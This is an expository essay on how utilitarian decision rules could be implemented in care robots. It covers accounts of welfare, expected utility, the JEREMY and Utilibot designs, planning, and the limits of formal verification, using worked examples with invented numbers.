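# Utilitarian Decision Rules in Care Robots and the Problem of Estimating Everyone's Welfare

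## What a utilitarian rule asks of a care robot

A care robot helps patients, older people or their carers in a hospital, care home or private home. Some care robots fetch and carry things, some lift people, and some keep them company. Much of this work serves one person at a time and needs no moral theory, but sometimes a robot's action will leave one person better off and another worse off. The field of machine ethics studies how a robot should choose in such cases. One possible answer comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory whose classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. A utilitarian robot would estimate how each available action would change the welfare of everyone affected, add up the changes, and take the action with the greatest total.

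The idea appeals to engineers because it looks like arithmetic. According to an article on the robotics site Robohub, a robot that judges actions by their consequences seems possible to build, but it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, also count the "apparent ability to quantify goods and harms" as a strength of utilitarianism. They then ask which kind of wellbeing the robot should count, how far into the future it should look, and whether it should put its owner before everyone else.

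### Act utilitarianism and the accounts of welfare

Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone affected equally. If two residents of a care home call at once, one because she is cold and the other because he is choking, the right action is to go to him, whichever of them pays more for the room. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, names four elements that all utilitarian theories share: consequentialism (only results matter), welfarism (the results that matter are changes in welfare), impartiality, and aggregationism (the welfare of different people adds up to one total).

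A utilitarian rule asks a care robot to produce the greatest total welfare, which the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misstates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that an act can please most people and still fail to produce the best total if the few lose much more than the many gain. For example, a robot that plays dance music in a lounge may give nine residents slight pleasure but frighten the tenth so badly that silence would produce more total welfare.

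Welfare means how well a person's life or present state goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats health as at most one part of welfare, though the two are easily equated in a hospital. Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families, which can judge the same case differently. Suppose a woman with dementia spends her afternoons with a robot cat that she believes is alive. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, and would say the afternoons go well because she enjoys them. Desire theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants, and would say the afternoons go less well if she wants a living cat, even if she never finds out that hers is a robot. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whatever they feel about them, and would say the afternoons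 go less well because her belief is false and the relationship is missing.

The case is close to real practice. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues reviewed 248 publications and found that deception was a frequent worry. Some sources rated the risk highest for robots that look like people or animals and for patients with dementia.

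Each account has a well-known weak point. Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that feeds a person nothing but pleasant illusions for life. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. Desire theories have trouble with misinformed or disordered wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers to die merely because of clinical depression. A desire theory could count only the desires that a person would keep if well informed and after therapy, but a care robot has no access to those. Objective lists can give a high score to someone who is miserable and wants none of the things on the list.

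The three accounts of welfare agree in most daily care. For example, giving water to a thirsty man is good for him on all three. They differ on refused treatment, comforting falsehoods and risky pleasures, and in those cases the programmer's choice of account can change which action ranks highest.

### Expected utility

The robot does not know what will happen when it acts, so it needs a way to score actions by their possible outcomes. A utility is a number that stands for a person's welfare in an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

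Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot on night duty hears a thump from a bedroom, and the chance that the resident has fallen is 10 per cent. Compared with staying put, looking in is worth 50 if he has fallen, because help comes early, and −2 if he has not, because it wakes him. Looking in therefore has an expected utility of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−2) = 3.2, so the robot should look in. If the chance of a fall were only 3 per cent, the expected utility would be −0.44, and the robot should let him sleep.

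The classic utilitarians held that whether an act is right depends on what actually happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the runaway. On the classic view she acted wrongly, though blamelessly, but she acted rightly if rightness depends on the consequences she could reasonably expect. A machine that has to act immediately can use only expected consequences, whatever an inquiry later concludes from the results.

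### A standard of rightness and a decision procedure

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished a standard of rightness, which states what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, the steps an agent follows to choose. He argued that people confuse the two when they make the old objection that nobody could apply utilitarianism because it would require working out every consequence of every act for every person for all time. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers play without calculating forces. Bentham himself did not expect anyone to run through his calculus before every moral judgement.

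Utilitarians often argue that most people should not calculate consequences in most circumstances, because they would miscalculate and do harm. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. A nurse who washes her hands between patients out of habit does better by the utilitarian standard than one who stops each time to estimate the benefit.

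This reply saves the theory, but it doesn't give a programmer a procedure to implement. An action can meet the standard without anyone being able to tell that it does, but a robot's program has to choose motor commands using the sensor readings available at the time. The golfer can ignore physics because she has learned her swing through practice, whereas a robot has no way of choosing actions until a programmer supplies one. That could be a calculation of total welfare, a list of fixed rules, or behaviour learned in training. All of these are decision procedures, and the standard is useful for comparing them.

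*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the "simplest and most obvious version" of act-consequentialism as the one that uses the same test to judge actions and to choose them. The agent calculates the expected value of each option and picks the highest. A robot that adds up everyone's welfare before each move would follow this version. How well it did by its own standard would depend on how good its estimates were, and if they were poor enough, a utilitarian would have to recommend a robot that does not calculate.

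### Ethics built in and ethics reasoned out

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. Implicit ethical agents are machines with ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety features. His examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.

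A lifting robot that stops when the pressure on a patient's ribs passes a set limit is an implicit agent. A robot that compares the patient's discomfort with the strain on the carer's back, and chooses how to lift accordingly, is an explicit one. Neither needs feelings or free will. Moor reserves the category of full ethical agents for beings with consciousness, intentionality and free will, such as normal adult humans, and advises robot builders to aim lower. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent may merely act as if it had general principles.

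Designers can do the utilitarian calculation in advance and build the result into the robot as a limit (the implicit kind), or they can have the robot calculate as it works (the explicit kind). Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) think the implicit kind is clearly better where it is possible, because engineers can evaluate the robot's moral choices while they build it and give assurances about what it will do. They see explicit reasoning as the only option where the setting is unpredictable or too complex. A care home can be both, with residents who wander, visitors who come and go, and needs that change by the hour, so the argument for built-in limits gets weaker as the robot's tasks get broader.

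Moor also cautions that even if a robot is competent to decide what a woman should eat for her next meal, she may still justifiably want to decide for herself, and greater accuracy would not change this. He is more willing to hand over decisions that humans have handled badly, and suggests that a robot might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and with less bias than the officials did. That task involves triage, which means ranking people, and the utilitarian sum plays its largest role in such rankings.

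### What care robots do

Leineweber and colleagues divide care robots into two overlapping groups: physically assistive machines, which help with bringing, carrying and lifting, and social robots, which talk to older people or connect them with others. Their literature search ended in early 2023 and covers what ethicists discuss, so it does not show how many machines are in use. In 2021, Pirni and colleagues listed machines by name, including My Spoon, which feeds people, and a Sanyo machine that washes them. The table lists other uses from these two works, and its last column adds where each could force a choice between people.

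| Task | Examples | Where one person's gain can be another's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Care-o-bot, which moves objects around a room | Two people wait for the same robot |
| Reminders | Nursebots, which prompt older people to eat, drink and take medicine | Seldom; the usual conflict is between a person's wishes and her own health |
| Monitoring | Robots that track health and wellbeing | An alarm calls a nurse away from someone else |
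| Lifting | RIBA, which moves patients from place to place | Two patients need moving, or a gentler lift for the patient means more strain for the carer |
| Company | Pepper, a talking humanoid; Giraff, which links users to family or carers remotely | Several lonely residents share one machine |

Most of these conflicts arise when people share a robot and have to wait their turn, so a robot that serves one person in her own flat will meet few of them. It can still meet a severe one. Pirni and colleagues imagine a patient at home with guests when fire spreads from the kitchen, and ask whom the robot should save. They write that it seems morally fitting for the robot to take a general point of view and not consider only its owner. They also note that people may lose interest in a machine that might leave them to save a guest, which could slow adoption.

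### Law and thresholds

Some people close to the industry think that care robots will not face such dilemmas. For *Ethics and Accountability of Care Robots*, Rajamäki and Helin interviewed five people in Finland in early 2022: a lawyer, a practical nurse, the head of a robotics company, a relative of an elderly person and a technology consultant. They concluded that legislation and the logic of the algorithms prevent the situations that academics worry about.

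A care robot works under the same legal rules as a health worker. A patient who is not under guardianship may refuse treatment, and where the law permits physical intervention, the nurse held that a human employee should keep ultimate control. The company head said that a robot should face only binary decisions, so that any error lies in how it read its surroundings. In this view, the remaining ethical question is where to set the threshold at which a reading counts as an emergency. The robot will miss patients in trouble if the threshold is too high, and false alarms will make it useless if the threshold is too low. Rajamäki and Helin found no consensus on the right values.

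Five interviews are weak support for such a broad conclusion, and the claim about binary decisions is design advice that a manufacturer can ignore. The legal point is stronger, but it concerns protecting one patient from unwanted treatment, not deciding which of two willing patients gets the robot first.

Setting a binary threshold also involves ethical judgments, including whose welfare to count. With the scores used for the thump in the night, looking in is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fall exceeds 2/52, a little under 4 per cent. Suppose the robot can only alert the one nurse on duty, and each alert interrupts her care of another resident, who loses 5. The break-even chance rises to 7/52, about 13 per cent. A man whose chance of having fallen is 10 per cent gets a visit under the first threshold but not under the second, solely because the second counts the other resident's loss.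 With a fixed threshold, a designer makes this choice instead of the robot, months earlier and for people the designer has never met.

### The six inputs

So the same entries are necessary whether the robot adds up welfare on the spot or a designer does it beforehand. Act utilitarianism supplies the instruction to pick the highest total and to count everyone equally. The designer, or some system that the designer trusts, has to supply the rest:

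1. The actions open to the robot, such as looking in, alerting the nurse or staying where it is. An option missing from the list cannot win, however good it would have been.
2. The possible outcomes of each action, with a decision about how far ahead to follow them. The resident may be on the floor or asleep, and if asleep he may lie awake afterwards.
3. The people whose welfare each action changes, including those the robot cannot observe, like the resident whom the nurse leaves.
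4. A welfare score for each person in each outcome. This requires an account of welfare and a scale, perhaps one that health services already use, such as the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies time lived by a score for health.
5. A probability for each outcome, given the action and what the sensors report.
6. A way to add across people, so that 5 points lost by one resident and 5 gained by another stand for equal amounts of welfare. Asking people what they prefer will not establish this. Each person's answers rank that person's own options, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they do not show whose preference is the stronger.

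## Writing the rule as a sum over people

Once someone has supplied the six inputs, the rest of a utilitarian program is short. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one called JEREMY, which implements hedonistic act utilitarianism and so counts only pleasure and displeasure as welfare. The team that wrote it, an ethicist working with computer scientists, started with this theory because it is clearly an attempt to make ethics computable.

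### How JEREMY chooses

JEREMY has no sensors, so a user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then gives two rough estimates. The estimate of pleasure is very pleasurable (scored 2), somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) or very displeasurable (−2). The estimate of likelihood is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user repeats this for every affected person and every action.

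For each action, JEREMY multiplies each person's pleasure score by its likelihood and adds up the products. It then shows the user the action with the highest total. If several actions tie for the highest total, it shows them all, because the theory treats them as equally right. In outline:

```
for each action:
    total[action] = 0
    for each person the action affects:
        total[action] = total[action] + pleasure × likelihood
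show every action whose total is the highest
```

JEREMY's sum is rougher than the one for the thump in the night, which had separate terms for a fall and a false alarm. JEREMY takes only one estimate per person, so if a walk will probably please a man but may also sprain his ankle, the user has to combine both in one answer. The scale is also very compressed, since the strongest possible effect on one person counts 1.6, only eight times the weakest, which counts 0.2. A small chance of a mild pleasure for each of nine people therefore adds up to 1.8, which outweighs one person's near-certain agony.

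The loop gives every person the same weight, but one more multiplication would allow the weights to differ. In the 1991 workshop paper *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips wrote the general form as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the good that comes to person i and wᵢ is that person's weight. An egoist gives herself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. Someone concerned about justice might give more weight to people who are worse off. Utilitarian weights are all equal, so JEREMY's code leaves them out.

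By 2007 the formula had gained another factor:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over the people affected

Intensity still runs from 2 to −2, and duration is measured in a unit of time such as days. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, trace the need for duration back to Bentham and add that a human trying to follow the theory would need the same information.

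### A ward with one nurse

Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot stands at the bedside of Mr B, who is unsteady and may fall if he gets up alone. Across the ward, Ms A is in pain. The only nurse is out of earshot at the end of the corridor, so the robot would have to leave Mr B to call her.

| | Call the nurse | Stay with Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| Ms A | Her pain eases: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | She has to wait: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
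| Mr B | He feels uneasy alone: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | He avoids a fall: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| The nurse | She has to break off her work: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | No change: 0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The robot calls the nurse. The margin between the best total and the second best is only 0.1. The example deliberately uses a small margin to show how a single answer can reverse the choice. If the interruption were very displeasurable to the nurse, the total for calling would be −0.5.

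Mr B's possible fall appears in the table once, as something that staying prevents. A user might easily enter it again as a harm of calling, by changing his −1 to −2. The program would count the same fall twice, the total for calling would drop to −0.2, and the robot would stay. The formula does not set a baseline for the scores, so whoever enters them has to choose one and use it for every score.

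Duration can change the result far more than this. Suppose Ms A's relief would last four hours and her wait one hour, the nurse's interruption and Mr B's unease would each last a quarter of an hour, and a fall would leave Mr B in pain for two days. With durations measured in hours, the 2007 formula scores calling at 6.4 − 0.125 − 0.2, or about 6.1, and staying at 48 − 0.8 = 47.2. The robot now stays, by a margin of about 41. The intensity of each person's feelings is the same as before, but the longest-lasting effect now far outweighs all the others.

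### Bentham's seven dimensions

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham named seven things that determine the value of a pleasure or pain. JEREMY includes intensity, certainty and extent (the number of people affected), and the 2007 formula adds duration. Neither includes propinquity (how soon the feeling comes), fecundity (the chance that more of the same follows) or purity (the chance that the opposite does not follow).

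Bentham's procedure starts with one person. You add up the pleasures and pains that the act first produces for her, then those that follow from them, and subtract the total pain from the total pleasure. You repeat this for everyone else whose interests are at stake and add the results together. Accounting for fecundity and purity means following the consequences past the first effect. Extent is the number of people for whom you repeat the procedure, rather than a score within it.

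In *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) used Bentham's dimensions to examine whether it is right to tell a patient that death is near. They scored the dimensions on a scale from −1 (greatest pain) to +1 (greatest pleasure) and chose the endpoints arbitrarily.

| Dimension | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.9 | The news is deeply distressing, though some people find other states worse than death |
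| Duration | 0 | The distress and the value of knowing the truth both last until death |
| Certainty | 0 or below | Distress is more likely than relief, but both can happen |
| Propinquity | 0 or below | Distress comes soon and relief, if any, comes later |
| Fecundity and purity | −1 | Pain is likely to lead to more pain |
| Extent | +1, growing with the number of people | Families suffer more when a death takes them by surprise |

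Post and colleagues argue that extent should outweigh all the other scores because it grows with the number of people, and they conclude that telling the patient is justifiable. The patient's scores add up to between −1.9 and −3.9, depending on how far certainty and propinquity fall below zero. Two to four relatives at +1 each would be enough to outweigh the patient.

Those relatives' scores were not estimated the way the patient's were. Bentham would have had someone estimate the intensity, duration and certainty of each relative's relief, whereas here every relative receives the highest score on the scale. The zero for duration is also a problem. Post and colleagues used it to mean that good and bad effects last equally long, but the 2007 formula would multiply the patient's distress by zero and so leave it out of the total.

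They present the scale mainly as an aid to deliberation. They also consider a fuller version, with scores for every person affected and coefficients for things like age and distance from the event. They think collecting all these values would be extremely complicated, and that a doctor would probably not have them when deciding. They also insist that reducing the dying patient's suffering must always come first, a priority that act utilitarianism does not give to anyone.

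### Would a machine do it better?

Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of JEREMY might follow utilitarianism better than a person does, because it would do the arithmetic strictly instead of estimating as people do, be impartial, and consider all possible actions.

The ward needs only six products, which a nurse could work out by hand, so a computer's more reliable arithmetic matters little there. It would matter more in a large hospital, where one decision can affect hundreds of patients. Even there, it wouldn't improve the entries, which come from words like "somewhat" and "very", so a total of 0.3 is less exact than it looks.

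The loop is impartial in that it treats every row alike. If Ms A and Mr B swapped names, the result would be the same. But this prevents favouritism only in the addition, because people fill in the rows. A user who is fond of Ms A can describe her relief as very pleasurable when it is only somewhat pleasurable, and JEREMY cannot detect the exaggeration.

The claim of thoroughness is the weakest. JEREMY compares only the actions that its user thinks of. A sensible person on the ward might raise the rail on Mr B's bed before going for the nurse, but the table has no column for that action. Robots that generate their own options also have to leave most of them out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes two robot systems from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that simulate the consequences of actions before choosing. The earlier system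 divided the floor into a grid and evaluated every move on it, while the later one, on a more complex humanoid robot, evaluated only a sample of moves.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* makes the case for machines with an imagined care agent called HedonMed. It argues that people get tired and stop deliberating too early, while a machine can continue until it has covered every relevant factor. HedonMed looks for an action that is good enough rather than the best one. If Peter needs the only available medicine to survive and Paul needs it for a small, tolerable pain, HedonMed gives it to Peter. Its superiority depends on having all the necessary information about its patient's body and mind, which no existing machine has. When HedonMed runs short of time or information, it uses rules of thumb.

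Anderson and colleagues attach the same condition, saying that a machine can do at least as well as a human if it has the data a human would need. They regard getting the data as a problem for AI in general, and for now they would have people type it in. They replaced the single sum with a system of several duties for a different reason, which is that most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism conflicts with intuition.

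### Separating the data from the decision

Michael and Susan Anderson treat supplying the data and computing the right action as separate challenges. If they are right, ethicists and programmers can perfect the sum while other engineers work on the sensors.

JEREMY is evidence for their view, since it adds up whatever numbers it receives. Dennis and Fisher propose a similar division for robots in general. In their design, each module gathers evidence about one ethical feature of the situation, and a separate arbiter weighs the results and decides. Engineers can then improve a module that detects falls without changing the arbiter, which compares a fall with an interruption.

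The systems that Dennis and Fisher surveyed are less encouraging, because in the published case studies, those that reasoned from logical descriptions of a situation either gathered evidence in very simple ways or relied on an oracle, a stand-in that gives the program its information in the right form. One system monitors conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers can misread them and the quality of care may suffer. The system listens for cues such as raised voices and steps in with a remark or a gesture. A utilitarian would also want to know whether a patient feels humiliated, which is much harder to detect than a raised voice.

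The division may also not be clean, because collecting data is itself an action that affects welfare. The robot could go and ask Ms A how bad her pain is, but then it would leave Mr B alone. "Ask Ms A" therefore belongs on the list of actions, with its own total, which the robot must estimate before it has her answer. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* accepts this and counts the downsides of gathering information as part of the choice.

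The list of options raises a similar problem. In the later Bristol system, the ordinary control software proposed a few moves and the ethical layer scored them. Dennis and Fisher point out that the control software must already have been using ethical considerations, because it proposed moves that abandoned the robot's task to help someone. So part of the ethical decision came before the scoring.

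The choice of moral theory also affects which data the robot should collect. A hedonist would have it ask Ms A how much it hurts. A desire theorist would have it ask what she wants, and she might prefer to stay in pain for another hour to keep a clear head for her daughter's visit. Even a very good pain sensor therefore suits hedonism better than desire theory. Dennis and Fisher also write that wellbeing is hard to capture in a function. Designers replace it with features that a machine can handle, and simulation works much better for some of these than for others. It can predict a collision, but it is little help with risks to a person's autonomy.

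The division therefore holds inside the program, once the numbers are there, but not in the design of the robot. It also makes the arithmetic look more important than it is. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) warns that the sum of utilities only seems trivial to compute. *Bounded Morality* (2026) treats moral theories as ways to allocate limited computation. In its model, a utilitarian agent uses most of its computation to represent as many affected people as it can, looks a moderate distance ahead, and then simply adds. This strategy is efficient when the effects on different people are nearly independent, but otherwise it requires much more computation. On the ward the effects are linked, because a nurse who comes to Ms A's bed can also keep an eye on Mr B.

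Designers of newer robots still leave many of the entries to people. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a robot with a utility function inspired by utilitarianism. A user specifies an ethical profile with ranked dispositions, and the robot tries to optimise outcomes by that user's measures. The profile supplies the entries the robot needs, but the resulting rule is quite different from act utilitarianism, because if Ms A's profile governs the robot, her values determine how much Mr B's fall counts.

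### What formal verification can prove

Engineers can make sure the arithmetic is right through formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to establish that a system meets a specification. One common technique is model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system and checks whether a stated property ever fails.

JEREMY's ward problem is small enough to check completely. Each of the six entries combines one of five pleasure scores with one of three likelihoods, so there are 15 possibilities per entry and 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, possible tables. A computer could check every table to confirm that the program always shows the action with the highest total and that swapping two people's names never changes the choice. The second check would prove that the addition is impartial.

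Such a check can find bugs. Computers usually store 0.8 and 0.2 only approximately, so two totals that should tie may differ in the last digit. The program would then show only one action as right, although both are right under the theory. A programmer can avoid this by using the whole numbers 8, 5 and 2 instead.

The check cannot show that Ms A is in pain. All 11.4 million tables pass, including the ones that describe the ward wrongly. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, explain this limit with the traditional engineering distinction between verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which means checking whether they built the correct system. Their example is a robot that ranked its tasks by Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety above obedience, and obedience above the robot's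 survival. Model checking established that the robot would choose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or the second. It did not establish that anyone should want a robot to follow these laws.

Dennis and Fisher argue against relying on the people concerned to approve the entries in advance, and give an example of a mistake from their own work. They had programmed a smart home to evacuate its residents if there was a fire at night. The residents' safety scored 10, and having the lights on scored −1 because it uses electricity. The home did not evacuate them, because it was following the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as a bad effect, and the residents could not leave until the lights were on.

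Under a utilitarian sum, the same entries give 10 − 1 = 9, and everyone gets out. The score of −1 for electricity is harmless under this rule but could be deadly under another, and someone who approved the scores without working through the rule would probably have missed the danger. Dennis and Fisher suggest stating the right answer for particular scenarios, such as a fire, and checking that the system always gives it.

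Other methods of checking have similar limits. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) recounts a proposal for an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. But if both work from the same description of the case, an error in it will mislead them both. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, give a precise account of agents that act to bring about states that fit their values, but explicitly leave aside whether the propositions such an agent accepts are true.

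*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verifies a robot's "consequence engine", which predicts what each action would lead to and removes the worse ones. The underlying scheme scores a safe person 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. The engine adds up these scores over the humans, keeps the actions with the lowest sum, and considers harm to the robot only to break ties. For the humans, this rule is the same as JEREMY's, except that it sums harm instead of pleasure.

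Earlier experiments had used small wheeled robots, some of which played the part of humans. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. For the proof, Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory floor with a simulated five-by-five grid, because model checking needed a finite number of states. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole. One of them sometimes did, because the hole lay between him and the robot.

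They did prove the narrower claim that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a clear path to him, it will never come to believe that he has fallen in. This claim is only about the robot's beliefs, so the proof still holds if its sensors put Mr B in bed while he is on the floor.

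## Predicting what each action will do

JEREMY's user enters how likely each effect is, but a robot working alone has to predict the effects of its actions itself. It needs a model of how people and their surroundings change, and the model has to produce a prediction while there is still time to act.

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches a household robot that would make such predictions about its user's health. Utilibot would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while watching for medical emergencies. Engineers had made the Care-O-bot safer by restricting how it moves during certain actions, but Cloos thought a robot that learns new tasks would have to work out for itself what is safest. The design's standard of rightness is act utilitarianism, and its decision procedure is to maximise expected utility. The paper reports no tests of the design.

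### Utilibot's model of a person and a home

The user would wear a sensor unit that transmits heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. A program with four modules would use these readings to choose actions.

The User Network predicts the user's health. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. For example, one table gives the chance of a stroke for someone with high blood pressure. Designers would take the figures from experts, case studies and published statistics, and the robot would adjust them using the user's answers to a medical questionnaire. The network repeats at each time step, so the robot can estimate the user's probable next state from the current readings.

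The Environment Network does the same for household dangers. Its tables give, for example, the chance of a fall on a wet floor, and it marks the places where injuries are likely on a map of the home.

The Decision Network combines these two networks, adds the robot's possible actions, and assigns a utility to each outcome. This is only enough to choose a single action, so the Wellnet Planner handles series of actions in which the value of each depends on what the robot does later.

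The probability tables are harder to fill in than they look in the diagram. A utilitarian calculation needs the probability of each outcome if the robot acts, but most health statistics record what happened to people whom someone else chose to treat. Patients who receive oxygen are sicker on average than patients who don't, so a table copied from hospital records could show a higher death rate among those who received it. A robot that used this table to predict the effect of giving oxygen would withhold it from people who need it. Designers have to correct for such differences between patients or use data from randomized experiments.

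### Planning several steps ahead

The planner treats the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities can depend only on the present state and action, so if a woman's two falls last week make another one more likely, the present state has to include them.

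A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Utilibot would find it by policy iteration, a method that starts with any policy and repeatedly improves it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Tea has spilled on the kitchen floor. Every ten minutes the spill remains, the risk of a fall subtracts 2 points. Mopping subtracts 5 points because it makes the whole floor slippery for ten minutes, after which the floor is dry and safe. The discount factor is 0.9 per ten minutes.

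1. Start with the policy of leaving the spill. It costs 2 now, 1.8 in the next ten minutes, 1.62 in the ten minutes after that, and so on. The total is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the spill has a value of −20.
2. Look for a better first action. Mopping gives −5, while leaving the spill gives −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. The policy changes to mopping.
3. Work out the values again. The spill now has a value of −5. Leaving it for ten more minutes and then mopping would give −2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −6.5, which is worse. The policy stays the same, so the method stops.

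A robot that compared only the next ten minutes would leave the spill, because leaving it reduces welfare by 2 and mopping reduces it by 5. The right choice also depends on how long the spill will last. If it dries by itself within ten minutes, leaving it reduces welfare by 2 in total, and mopping is a mistake.

Choosing the discount factor is an ethical decision, though it looks technical. If the factor is 0.9 per ten minutes, a harm 24 hours from now counts for less than a millionth of the same harm now, so the robot would effectively ignore tomorrow's pain. A utilitarian who thinks pain matters equally whenever it happens would have to set the factor extremely close to 1.

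The rewards can contain ethical choices too. For emergencies, Cloos would assign a high reward to finding the phone or the patient and a high penalty to every other state. The designer has already decided that the robot should get help, and the planner only finds the quickest way to do it.

### The score for a fever

Utilibot's health scale runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. According to Cloos, the scale is not arbitrary because the best values, such as a blood pressure of 120/80, are the same for all humans. A body temperature of 108°F (about 42°C) or more scores −1000 because it is fatal, and a high fever of 104°F (40°C) "may receive" −800.

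Human physiology can set the two ends of this scale, but not the scores in between. If the score fell in a straight line from +1000 at a normal 98.6°F to −1000 at 108°F, 104°F would score about −150. The figure of −800 is a judgement about how bad a high fever is, and somebody has to make such a judgement for every state between perfect health and death.

The score matters because a robot that maximises expected utility uses it to decide which risks to take. Suppose a drug either cures the fever or kills the patient. With the fever at −800, the robot would give the drug whenever the chance of death was below 90 per cent. With the fever at −150, it would still accept any chance of death below about 57 per cent. For the robot to refuse every risk of death above one in a thousand, the fever would have to score +998. A score that seems reasonable as a rough description of severity can therefore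 be disastrous as a utility, which is one reason health economists ask people to value such states instead of taking the values from a thermometer.

States can also combine, and Cloos recognises that nobody could score every combination of readings. Cloos suggests grouping outcomes by their attributes instead, so that the harms of repeated strokes accumulate. If the robot adds the scores, a fever at −800 and an injury at −400 come to −1200, a worse score than death. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (2022) says that designing an appropriate utility function for a robot that deals with people is "(surprisingly) difficult".

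Vital signs also leave out every part of welfare except health. Cloos defends them as a starting point, arguing that health and safety are foundations of wellbeing. A second version of Utilibot would add pleasure and pain, using a questionnaire about how healthy the user feels.

Version 1.0 monitors one user, so it cannot weigh that user's welfare against anyone else's. Version 3.0 is the first to account for a second person, because it aims at happiness and therefore has to consider social relations. Cloos expects this to require game theory, since each person's choices affect how the other's turn out, and leaves the details to later research.

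### Aspirin for a stroke

If Utilibot recognised an emergency, it would call an ambulance, give the user a chewable aspirin, supply oxygen through a mask and send the user's vital signs to the dispatcher. Cloos describes these actions as non-threatening, and cites a 1997 manual of cardiac life support for the claim that aspirin greatly reduces the likelihood of death in someone having a stroke.

The aspirin could be dangerous. A blocked artery causes most strokes, but some are bleeds in the brain, which aspirin can make worse because it reduces clotting. Doctors need a brain scan to tell which kind of stroke a patient has, and Utilibot has no sensor that can distinguish them. The advice may originally have been about heart attacks, for which chewing an aspirin is common first aid.

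Suppose that aspirin improves the outcome by 20 points if the stroke is a clot and worsens it by 300 if it is a bleed, and that 15 per cent of strokes are bleeds. If the network includes only clots, aspirin has an expected utility of +20, so the robot gives it. If the network includes both, the expected utility is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 300 = −28, so the robot withholds it. In both cases, policy iteration finds the best policy for the model it receives, but it cannot detect an outcome that the designers left out.

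### Simulating each move

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave their robot a simulator instead of tables of probabilities. Dennis and colleagues later used model checking to study the rescue attempts of these small wheeled robots. The ethical robot, A, had to cross a 220 by 180 centimetre arena without entering a square hole that existed only in software. Another robot, H, played a human who could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

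Twice a second, A's consequence engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves to predict what would happen to both robots. The simulator ran on a nearby laptop at about 600 times real speed, and a tracking system in the laboratory supplied the robots' positions.

Winfield and colleagues explain the choice with a simplified case of four moves, where 0 means safe and 10 means fatal:

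| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
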